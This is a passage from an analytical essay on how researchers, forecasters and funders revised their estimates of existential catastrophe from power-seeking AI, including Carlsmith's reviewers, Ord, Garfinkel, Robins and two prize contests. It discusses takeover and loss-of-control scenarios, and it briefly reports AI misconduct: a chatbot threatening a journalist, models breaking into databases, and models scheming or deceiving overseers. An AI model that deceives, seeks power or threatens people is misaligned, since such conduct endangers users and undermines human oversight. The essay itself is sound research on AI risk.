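| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Society can correct failures fairly easily unless capability leaps or systems deceive people together for a long time |
| Wallace | 2% | APS systems are further away, and building them may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Warnings and feedback will prevent large failures |
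| Tarsney | 3.5% | Large failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
| Nanda | 9% | The discussion of deployment underrates human biases |
| Levinstein | 12% | Humans have advantages other than intelligence |
| Lifland | 30% | The method underrates the danger from having many developers |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | APS systems will probably arrive around 2030, and warnings may not come |
| Soares | Above 77% | Civilisation will respond incompetently |

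The computer scientist may have misread one of the premises, so that figure deserves little weight. Rohin Shah, who summarized the report for the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then thought the figure should be nearer 4%. He attributed most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his greater optimism about remedies.

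Carlsmith added Lifland's review to the published set in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Of the ten reviewers in the original set, seven gave a probability below 5%, and the median was 2%. If Carlsmith had moved toward the typical reviewer, his estimate would have fallen. But the mean was about 16%, because Soares and Kokotajlo gave such high probabilities, so giving every reviewer equal weight would have been a reason to raise the estimate. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith said the amount of disagreement disturbed him and that he was "hazily incorporating" it into his view, in no especially principled way, which could have moved his estimate in either direction.

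The reviewers also disputed different premises, which their totals don't show. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, but his other figures imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe if they do. Carlsmith's equivalent was 7.9%, so Wallace thought APS systems less likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but more dangerous. If Wallace had come to expect such systems soon and kept his other figures, his estimate would have risen well above Carlsmith's original one. Garfinkel's would have reached only 1.4% under the same assumption, because he also doubted the later premises. The anonymous engineer thought APS systems very likely and hard to align, and was reassured almost entirely by the expectation that people would catch the problem before it did serious damage.

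Thorstad reached his estimate of about one in five million by assigning 0.1% to the alignment premise and 0.5% to disempowerment. He asked Carlsmith for a stronger case that AI systems would pursue power whatever their goals. He makes the same complaint in his 2026 paper, so the arguments published in between evidently did not satisfy him.

Carlsmith had tried to allow for disagreement before he saw any of these figures. He wrote in the report that the people he most often discussed AI risk with were heavily selected for being worried about it, and that his probabilities already included a rough correction for this. He therefore expected some of the scepticism in the reviews, which would have weakened their effect on him even if he found them reasonable.

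### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Soares and Lifland objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. Soares thought that people avoid sounding certain, so they tend to give probabilities near 50% when asked about each step in an argument. If they give 50% for every step, the product is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those values, and Soares suspected that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence.

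He also thought people fail to imagine what each premise, if true, would imply for the next. If the first few premises have come true, they probably share a cause, such as incompetent governments, which should make the later ones close to certain. Failing to account for this is sometimes called the multi-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that this did not help, because only one item on such a list has to come true, so the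 same reluctance to sound certain makes survival look too likely.

Soares preferred to treat survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. He used the figures to illustrate the argument and did not endorse them. Carlsmith found the framing helpful but denied that humanity strictly needs all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. In his view, arguments differ in how many separate things they require. For example, the probabilities should be multiplied if somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the case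 for AI catastrophe has at least three separate steps, and that scenarios outside his premises did not account for most of the risk.

Lifland made a related point in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* by comparing the problem to a board game. Players look for positions from which they can expect to win, and he wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a position in which no developer anywhere will deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. They may then forget that each new developer is another chance for things to go wrong. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a stable position matters, but he thought a full account of winning would also have to cover human misuse of AI and unrelated risks to humanity. Lifland accepted that unrelated risks were outside the project's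 scope but maintained that forecasters need to know which situations would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe. His own estimate rises from 30% to between 35% and 40% if he counts any catastrophe caused through AI.

Sempere pointed out that a simple breakdown like Carlsmith's may give a lower estimate than people's intuition because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong. Carlsmith similarly warned in the report that people who estimate the probability of catastrophe directly can overlook how many conditions it depends on.

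Several reviewers gave figures that show how large the gap between the two methods can be. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he attributed the difference partly to the multi-stage fallacy. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. Garfinkel, commenting on Carlsmith's page of reviews, was surprised that his own premises implied only 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. In odds, these gaps are factors of about 2.4, 1.5 and 5. Applied to Carlsmith's original 5%, corrections of those sizes would give roughly 11%, 7% and 21%, so two of the three would take him past 10% without any new belief about AI.

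Carlsmith appears to have accepted some of this criticism. When Garfinkel wrote that he was sympathetic to the possibility of a downward bias, Carlsmith answered that he was too, and that he was thinking about how to address it. He voiced the same concern in his 2022 talk, immediately after announcing the higher figure, but as an additional worry rather than the reason he had raised the probabilities of his premises. This criticism most clearly changed how he saw his 5% estimate, and it came both from a reviewer whose own estimate was above 77% and from one whose estimate was below 1%.

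### Superforecasters on the same premises

In 2023 Carlsmith received a much larger set of sceptical estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to review the report and complete nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. The new survey also asked whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave them a different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed.

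The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares the results with Carlsmith's own estimates from 2021.

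| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about everything up to deployment. Their first three medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it quite likely that people would build these systems and find them hard to align, but very unlikely that the resulting failures would cause humanity to lose control. Grace had disputed the same part of the standard case when she argued that a clever machine is still much weaker than a society.

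Some of the gap is about values. Carlsmith regarded the sixth premise as largely a philosophical question, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But if his 95% for that premise replaces the forecasters' 40%, the product of their medians is still only 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about what would happen.

The product of the six medians is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the group gave for all the premises being true. Such a gap can arise simply because the median of products need not equal the product of medians, so it is poor evidence for Soares's objection. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. The product of these is 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% but covers a period that ends 130 years later. Carlsmith noted that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems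 are compatible because the definitions differ, but he questioned whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved toward the superforecasters "somewhat" but not heavily, and gave three reasons for not moving further. The written arguments he had read hadn't changed his mind much. When he didn't find forecasters' arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did.

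He reasoned that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view or led him to raise his estimate, so to be consistent he had to move at least a little the other way when their numbers weren't higher. The adjustment could be small because he would probably have expected lower numbers from them. He listed other evidence that had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the fact that neither markets nor academic economists seemed to expect explosive growth from AI.

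Sceptics clearly influenced this leading estimate, since Carlsmith acknowledged it himself. But he was responding mainly to the fact that careful forecasters disagreed with him, and much less to their reasons. He gave no new figure, so the size of the change is unknown. The gap between his estimate and theirs was also wider than the table suggests, because his had risen above 5% by 2023.

Carlsmith has also condensed the report for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited. When he announced that version, he put the chance that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity at "greater than 10%". The change of horizon from 2070 to his lifetime probably matters little, because he chose 2070 as a date he expected to live to see. In an essay written after GPT-4's release, Carlsmith said he now put less weight on his gut feeling, which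 was comparatively sceptical of the risk. That would tend to raise his estimate, while the superforecasters' answers had lowered it. Since "greater than 10%" is only a lower bound, it doesn't show which effect was larger.

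## Toby Ord and other individuals who restated their estimates

Carlsmith raised his estimate and said little about why. Four years after *The Precipice*, Ord explained at length what had changed but did not revise his estimate.

### How Ord reached one in ten

In the book, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with unaligned AI accounting for more than half of that. He got the AI figure by multiplying a one-in-two chance that AI surpasses humanity by a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control. He based the one-in-two chance on what he saw as the overall view of AI experts.

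Ord acknowledged in a footnote that the expert view was shaky. On average, researchers in the survey he cited gave a 50% chance that, by 2061, AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the organisers asked a different group about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2138.

The one-in-five estimate depended more on Ord's judgement. He had in mind systems that learn by reinforcement, trying out actions and learning to repeat those that earn a reward. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and stop people from changing its reward.

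Ord warned that his probabilities did not simply summarise the arguments in *The Precipice*, because he knew more about the risks than would fit in a few pages. A critic who refuted one of those arguments therefore couldn't tell how much that should lower his one in ten estimate for AI catastrophe. But Ord also wrote that it wouldn't take all that much evidence to shift someone between one in ten and one in 100, and by that standard a good critique could have changed his estimate too.

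### The critic who offered one in 2,000

James Fodor, who wrote the critical review of *The Precipice* in 2020, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. He split the question into four steps and multiplied their probabilities. Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who later summarised Carlsmith's report, replied with his own estimates for the same steps.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Fodor | Shah |
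|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers control | 10% | 99% |
| All four | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Fodor doubted that AI researchers have any special skill at forecasting AI, but he gave the same even chance of AGI as Ord. Their estimates differ only in the chance of catastrophe given AGI. Ord put it at 20%, and Fodor's figures imply 0.1%.

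On power, Fodor pointed out that Ord credits humanity's success to creativity and cooperation as well as intelligence. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who acquired a large share of the world's power. Fodor replied that none of them was among the great minds of his time. They used loyalty, fear and political skill to take over existing organisations, and he thought a system without a body would struggle to do the same. On motive, he objected that Ord's reasoning fits an agent that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough or act out of habit. He added that developers might reach AGI by simulating a human brain, and could then teach it values much as parents teach children. On permanence, he argued that an AI intelligent enough to rule would also be able to change its goals, so bad initial goals need not be permanent.

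Shah agreed that Ord's argument about motive was weak, though he thought a better version existed. He rejected the other points. He said an AI system could practise politics through a screen, as everyone else was doing during the pandemic. He also argued that if some quality other than intelligence brings power, there is still a fair chance that future AI will have more of that quality than people. He gave a less than 1% chance that an AI system would subjugate humanity and later relent.

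Shah then changed the question because he expected many AI systems rather than a single dominant one. He merged the steps about power and motive and asked how likely it was that a large share of the world's AI systems would want power and could get it by working together. He put that at 10%, which brought his total to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8%. His estimate rose almost sevenfold, close to Ord's, because the new question covered more ways for things to go wrong.

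Fodor's figure is just as sensitive to small choices. He judged three of the steps "unlikely" and took that to mean a 10% probability for each. If he had used 30%, his answer would have been 1.35%, which is 27 times as high. He told readers not to take the numbers very seriously and defended them mainly as easier to inspect than Ord's.

Another participant in the discussion thought a compelling case for the danger could be made, but conceded that nobody had yet published a satisfactory one. He said the pieces were in people's heads and private notes. Someone who holds this view can accept much of the criticism of the published arguments without changing their estimate.

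In 2021, Shah used Carlsmith's premises to estimate a risk of about 4% by 2070. The lower figure is not evidence that he had changed his mind since his earlier estimate of 8%, because at a constant yearly risk, 4% over 49 years becomes 8% over a century.

### The talk of February 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, Ord described how four of the risks in his book had changed. He gave no new numbers, though he guessed his audience wanted them. He said the original numbers were rounded and "none of them have moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI, he saw many changes but "no clear direction for the overall risk".

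Ord rounds so coarsely that his restated estimate could hide a moderate change in either direction. But it shows that he hadn't accepted Fodor's view, which would have changed his estimate by far more than rounding could hide.

Ord's comments on climate change show that he was willing to lower an estimate. He distinguished between risks that fall because people act and risks that turn out to have been smaller all along. The risk from climate change had fallen in both ways. Countries had cut emissions below the path assumed in the direst predictions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A successful critique of AI risk would lower the estimate in the second way, by showing that the danger had always been smaller than Ord thought. But when he discussed AI in the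 talk, he attributed every change to events.

The shift to language models was the event that came closest to the critics' arguments. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to beat any opponent who tried to stop them. Ord said that because language models are not inherently agents, the classic Yudkowsky and Bostrom scenario he had focused on in the book didn't directly apply, and he called this "a big deal". He thought people would probably be able to turn language models into agents, but they didn't have to. Developers could use a safe non-agent to help make agents safe, or governments could ban advanced agents and still benefit from other systems.

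Language models had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, textbooks and academic ethics, so they had plenty of information about human values. The remaining problem was to make them act on those values. Ord thought their abilities might also level off near the human range, because they learn from text written at that level. He weighed these points against the cost of training, which had made once cautious and rather academic laboratories dependent on large companies that wanted products quickly and more control over the research.

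Ord thought competition had made the situation worse. In 2023 the race between a few laboratories became a race between some of the world's largest companies, as Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business. Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened a journalist and an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought the chatbot was only playing the part of someone who wanted revenge, but he counted it as the first AI system to turn on its own users. Google merged its two AI laboratories and focused on putting language models into products. Ord feared that the companies would resist useful regulation and make it harder for laboratories to stop if their systems became too dangerous.

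Ord thought AI governance had improved. In sixteen months, existential risk from AI had become a respectable concern for governments. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Over the following year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, warned publicly about the danger, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit on the subject.

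Ord's point about agents closely resembles what the critics had said. Fodor had complained in 2020 that Ord's case assumed, without good reason, an agent built by reinforcement learning, and Grace had argued in 2022 that useful systems needn't pursue goals in the dangerous way. But Ord said the field had changed direction since he wrote, not that his assumption had been unjustified from the start, and he cited neither critic. The critics may have helped him see sooner why language models mattered, though nothing in the talk confirms it. In any case, he judged the effect of language models on the risk to be mixed, so even if the critics deserved full credit for his point, that would not mean they had lowered his estimate.

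### What Ord has said since

In 2025 Ord told 80,000 Hours that AI was the area of his book where most had changed. By November of that year, part of the reassurance in his 2024 talk had weakened. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he discussed how language models, which were not agents at first, were now seeking goals and even scheming because developers had gone back to reinforcement learning. This is consistent with someone who updates his views as the technology changes, whether the changes are reassuring or worrying. If a critic had convinced him that agents were never likely, the return of reinforcement learning should have shaken his confidence more visibly.

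By July 2026, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months, but he thought AI systems that improve themselves would probably not set off an explosion in capability.

In 2020 Ord had given even odds that AI would surpass humanity during the century. He now gave even odds that something at least as demanding would happen within twelve years, so his probability for the next hundred years must be well above 50%. Suppose it is 90%. If he still thought the chance of catastrophe given AGI was 20%, his overall estimate would now be 18%. For it to stay at 10%, he would need to have lowered the 20% to about 11%. These are not Ord's figures, but repeating "one in ten" in 2026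 would imply that he thought AGI itself much less dangerous than before.

Ord gave reasons that could support either raising or lowering his estimate. He called it an extraordinary and unexpected advantage that current models write out their reasoning in words people can read, and he thought research that took this away might be among the most harmful ever done. He also favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, because humanity had not established that it would be safe or that anyone had the legitimacy to create it. His support for a moratorium doesn't reveal his estimate, since he had written in *The Precipice* that even a risk of one in 100 would be a key global priority.

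### Garfinkel's fall by a factor of ten

Among people who have explained a change in their estimates, Garfinkel is the clearest case of someone who lowered his by examining the arguments. He focused on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic arguments that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, would seek power to achieve it, and might become capable too suddenly for people to correct it.

Garfinkel accepted that a capable system could in principle have almost any goal. In his 2020 interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, he argued that we can infer little from this about the systems people will actually build. Engineers don't choose at random from all possible minds, and a system that behaves badly is usually not much use to them. He also questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn because nobody can write them down. Nobody can write down rules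 for recognising a face either, yet machine learning systems do it well. He saw little evidence that capability will leap suddenly. If it grows gradually, developers should meet small failures before large ones and have time to learn from them.

He said in the interview that his estimate had dropped by about an order of magnitude. Answering questions on the EA Forum afterwards, he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He meaningfully disagreed with only one of Ord's published estimates, the one for unaligned AI. He still thought the risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

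One reader worked backwards and supposed that Garfinkel must have started between 1% and 10%. As a rule of thumb, the reader suggested about 10% for people who find the classic arguments convincing and about 1% for people who don't but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel, whose own numbers were roughly the same, replied that these sounded reasonable. A fall from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, and a fall from 1% to 0.1% divides them by about 10, so the strength of the update hardly depends on where between 1% and 10% he started.

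He qualified this by saying that the classic arguments, if fully accepted, might support a probability well above 10%, and that he believed Ord had reached his figure by weighing several views against one another. A critique of the arguments lowers an estimate less if the estimator has already allowed for their being wrong. Suppose someone gives 30% weight to a view on which the risk is 30%, and 70% weight to a view on which it is 1%. Their overall estimate is 9.7%. A critique that halves the weight on the higher-risk view lowers the estimate to about 5.4%, which Ord could still round to one in ten.

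A forum member who kept a database of such estimates also replied, saying that Garfinkel's was the second lowest he had come across, after Fodor's, though few people had published one. He asked what the remaining probability was for: the classic scenario, a more gradual loss of control, deliberate misuse, or a general sense that something as momentous as AGI could go badly. If someone has given up the classic arguments, further criticism of them can't lower the part of their estimate that rests on this general sense.

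Garfinkel's case has two weaknesses as evidence. His earlier figure is a reconstruction, because he gave no number before his views changed, and his later figures are not quite consistent. His premises for Carlsmith's review implied 0.4% by 2070, which agrees with his 2020 range, but he said he would have expected a couple of percent, which is above that range. The whole fall is also no larger than the amount by which Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood. Garfinkel stands out because he named the cause of the change and could explain it argument by argument. However, he was one of the critics himself, so his case shows that examining the classic arguments can lower a person's estimate a great deal, but it doesn't show that reading someone else's critique has the same effect.

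### Robins and the discounts he dropped

Liam Robins was a mathematics student at George Washington University with an interest in AI policy when he published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He is much less influential than Ord or Garfinkel, but he showed how he reached his estimate on two occasions, fourteen months apart, so readers can see exactly what changed it.

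Robins began with a list by the podcast host Liron Shapira of eleven claims that people use to reject the danger, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence leads to moral goodness. He gave each claim a probability and combined them into a 30.6% chance of doom by 2040. He then lowered this estimate three times, because past prophecies of doom had failed, because superforecasters put the risk very low, and because AI developers and senior officials did not seem alarmed. Later that month he revised the figures. He said an Anthropic experiment in which models misbehaved had led him to cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. His estimate of doom was now 37.5% before discounting and 3.38% after.

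He defended this estimate against Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an episode of Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, published on 15 July 2025. By the end of the episode, he had weakened all three discounts and raised his estimate to 8%. In August 2026 he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*.

| | June 2025, revised | July 2025, in the debate | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own model | 37.5% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
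| Failed prophecies | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight on their 0.88% |
| Developers and officials | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | Dropped |
| Result | 3.38% | About 8% | 17.42% |

A year of AI news changed his own model only slightly. Better AI agents and advances in mathematics strengthened his belief that AGI will probably exist by 2040. AI models that broke into databases while admitting it was wrong made him doubt that intelligence brings goodness. But because companies and governments had reacted to these incidents, he raised his probability that people would catch a misaligned AGI in time from 20% to 30%.

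His new model with the old discounts would have given 3.8%, and his old model with the new discounts would have given 15.5%. Measured in log-odds, the change in discounts accounts for over nine-tenths of the rise.

Events still contributed to the rise. Robins dropped the discount for developers and officials partly because they had begun to warn of the danger, and he trusted superforecasters less partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of an achievement in mathematics that it reached in July 2025. His reason for dropping the discount for failed prophecies didn't depend on events. Nobody can observe humanity's extinction, so people will always find that it hasn't happened yet. Shapira had made the same argument to him in the debate. Robins did not say he got it from Shapira, but the overlap suggests that an argument from the alarmed side had a lasting effect.

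In 2026 Robins compared his new estimate with 3.38%, his figure before the debate, rather than the 8% he gave at the end of it. His odds rose by a factor of 6 from 3.38%, but only 2.4 from 8%. People may not later remember the number they gave at the end of a long conversation as their view.

His new figure also depends heavily on how he averaged. He took a weighted mean of the probabilities, giving the superforecasters 60% and himself 40%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%, not far above his starting estimate. He acknowledged that he could have done it this way and that the 60% was largely arbitrary. The estimates he averaged also covered different events, since the superforecasters' 0.88% was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

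Neither post appears to draw on any of the internal critiques. In 2025 Robins was sceptical mainly because other people were, and he became less sceptical when he lost confidence in their judgment. Carlsmith had also deferred to superforecasters more than to their arguments, but he moved toward their view, while Robins moved away from the people he had deferred to.

### A fall from 5% to 1%

The forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* records a smaller and much less careful change in the opposite direction. Its writer felt somewhat less worried than a couple of years earlier, and thought the probability of doom had gone "vibewise" from 5% to about 1%, which divides the odds by about five.

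Most of the reasons concern the world around AI. Expected dates for AGI seemed to be moving later, which would give governments more time to regulate. Revenue seemed to be spreading across many companies, so no single company looked likely to escape control. The public was growing to dislike AI and would support efforts to slow it. The writer also cited humanity's long habit of expecting the apocalypse, which Robins abandoned as a consideration in 2026. Tension between the United States and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt at AGI were reasons for a higher estimate.

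A commenter asked why these considerations should lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, and the post contains no calculation to explain the drop. The writer had spent about half an hour on the post and gave the earlier figure from memory. The post is evidence that the writer's estimate fell and that news can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

| Person | Dates | Figures | Change in odds | Stated cause |
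|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020; February 2024 | One in ten; no new figure, "none of them have moved that far" | No large change | Language models mixed, racing worse, governance better |
| Garfinkel | Before mid-2020; 2020 | Roughly 1–10%, reconstructed; 0.1–1% | Divided by about 10 | His own examination of the classic arguments |
| Carlsmith | April 2021; May 2022 | 5%; above 10% | Multiplied by at least 2.1 | Higher probabilities for premises two to five, without saying why |
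| Robins | June 2025; August 2026 | 3.38%; 17.42% | Multiplied by 6 | Mostly dropping or weakening his discounts, partly AI news |
| Writer of *My AI vibes are shifting* | A couple of years before the post; the post | 5%, from memory; about 1% | Divided by about 5 | Later AGI, more companies, public dislike of AI, failed prophecies |

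## What the funders said before and after paying for criticism

Ord, Garfinkel and Robins reconsidered their estimates on their own initiative, while two funders invited the public to change theirs. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to move them far enough. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions. A funder that stated a probability, paid for the best objections and then stated the probability again would leave a record of its estimates before and after criticism, which individuals rarely do. Both funders stated probabilities, but only Open Philanthropy got as far as paying for objections.

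### The Future Fund's prizes

When the Future Fund launched its competition on 23 September 2022, it said its interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined closely enough. Its staff thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that they should focus on AI even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and a convincing answer would have changed how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

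The 15% was the probability that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential because it loses control of AGI. The fund counted AGI as developed once a computer program could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or once AI had changed the world as profoundly as such a program would. In a footnote, the fund attributed all its probabilities to Nick Beckstead, who led it, and warned that they did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the donors. The "Future Fund's estimate" is therefore one person's estimate, like Ord's or Carlsmith's.

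| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Prize | Fall needed | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | $500,000 | to 7% (odds divided by 2.3) | to 35% (odds multiplied by 3.1) |
| The same | 15% | $1.5 million | below 3% (divided by 5.7) | above 75% (multiplied by 17) |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | $500,000 | to 10% (divided by 2.25) | to 45% (multiplied by 3.3) |
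| The same | 20% | $1.5 million | below 3% (divided by 8.1) | above 75% (multiplied by 12) |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | $500,000 | to 30% (divided by 3.5) | no prize |

In odds, 15% is 3 to 17 and 7% is 7 to 93, which differ by a factor of 2.3. The terms slightly favoured sceptics, who needed a weaker argument than alarmed entrants did to win either prize on the risk question. The fund asked for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognise. A fall from 15% to 10% would have mattered to anyone tracking its views, but it would not have qualified for the $500,000.

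Beckstead had already read Carlsmith's report and its reviews. He was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and found his probabilities reasonable, though he thought the bottom line "perhaps somewhat low". He said the reviews were helpful to varying degrees, but that none would have won a large prize. They included Garfinkel's 0.4% and Thorstad's one in five million, so even the most sceptical reviewers had evidently not lowered Beckstead's odds by a factor of 2.3. He was not calling the critics' work poor. The fund offered a separate $200,000 for a "canonical critique" of its position, which an entrant could win without changing anyone's mind, and it named a 2021 work by Garfinkel among those that might have qualified.

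Beckstead's answers on timing are enough to convert his 15% into an unconditional estimate. He gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, and described a yearly chance that declines to about half its starting level by the end of the century. If that decline follows a straight line, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 42%, and 0.42 × 0.15 is about 6%. So in 2022, one of the movement's largest funders was working from an estimate close to the 5% Carlsmith had originally published the year before, although Beckstead's figure also covers catastrophes after 2070 if they result from AGI built before then.

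FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the contest's deadline of 23 December. The Future Fund's staff, whose beliefs the contest was meant to test, resigned before they could judge the entries. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. We therefore can't infer from the lack of a winner whether any entry would have persuaded the staff.

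### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) presented its contest as a successor to the Future Fund's and hoped that people who had started essays for the earlier competition would share them. It accepted work published between the day the Future Fund launched its prizes and 31 May 2023. Each essay had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead had given an estimate of 15% for nearly the same question as the second.

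The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, some working on global health and others on the long-term future. The foundation kept them anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their entries to one person's opinions. Before the contest, the judges' answers ranged from about 5% to about 50% on the question about catastrophe, and from about 10% to about 45% on AGI by 2043. The highest answer on catastrophe was 19 times the lowest when expressed as odds. This range is an awkward baseline because it shows only the two most extreme answers. It would have fallen to roughly 3% to 33% if every judge had halved their odds, but it could have stayed the same if only the judges in the middle had changed their minds.

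Judges based two-thirds of a finalist's score on how far the essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts involved. They could count an essay as informative if it changed the shape of their probability distribution without moving the central estimate, or if it showed what further research would be useful.

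Open Philanthropy's prizes also worked differently from the Future Fund's largest ones. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 only if an argument moved one of its probabilities past a published threshold, so a payment would have been evidence that it had changed its mind. Open Philanthropy promised six prizes, worth $225,000 in total, to the best entries it received, even if no judge's estimate changed.

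Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Five of the six winners wrote about risk. Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 award for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

### The winning arguments about risk

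Quintin Pope won one of the two first prizes for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which attacks an analogy behind some of the most pessimistic forecasts. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields and the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short span of evolutionary time. Pope thinks this happened because culture began to preserve what individuals learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost at death. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, since they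 already put most of their computing power into one large training run.

Pope still thinks AI progress could accelerate sharply, for example when AI systems begin to do much of the research. He expects this to be easier to manage, because developers can use existing systems to experiment on it. Commenting on Schukraft's announcement, Max H objected that the sharp left turn concerns systems at or above human level. Max H argued that such systems could reflect on their own training and deceive people after quite a small gain in ability, so it hardly matters whether the gain is sudden. Pope replied that the second part of his essay argued that gains at that level were manageable. Even if he is right, the essay may have given the judges little reason to change their views. Open Philanthropy described its published research, including Carlsmith's, as broadly representative of their views, and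 Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

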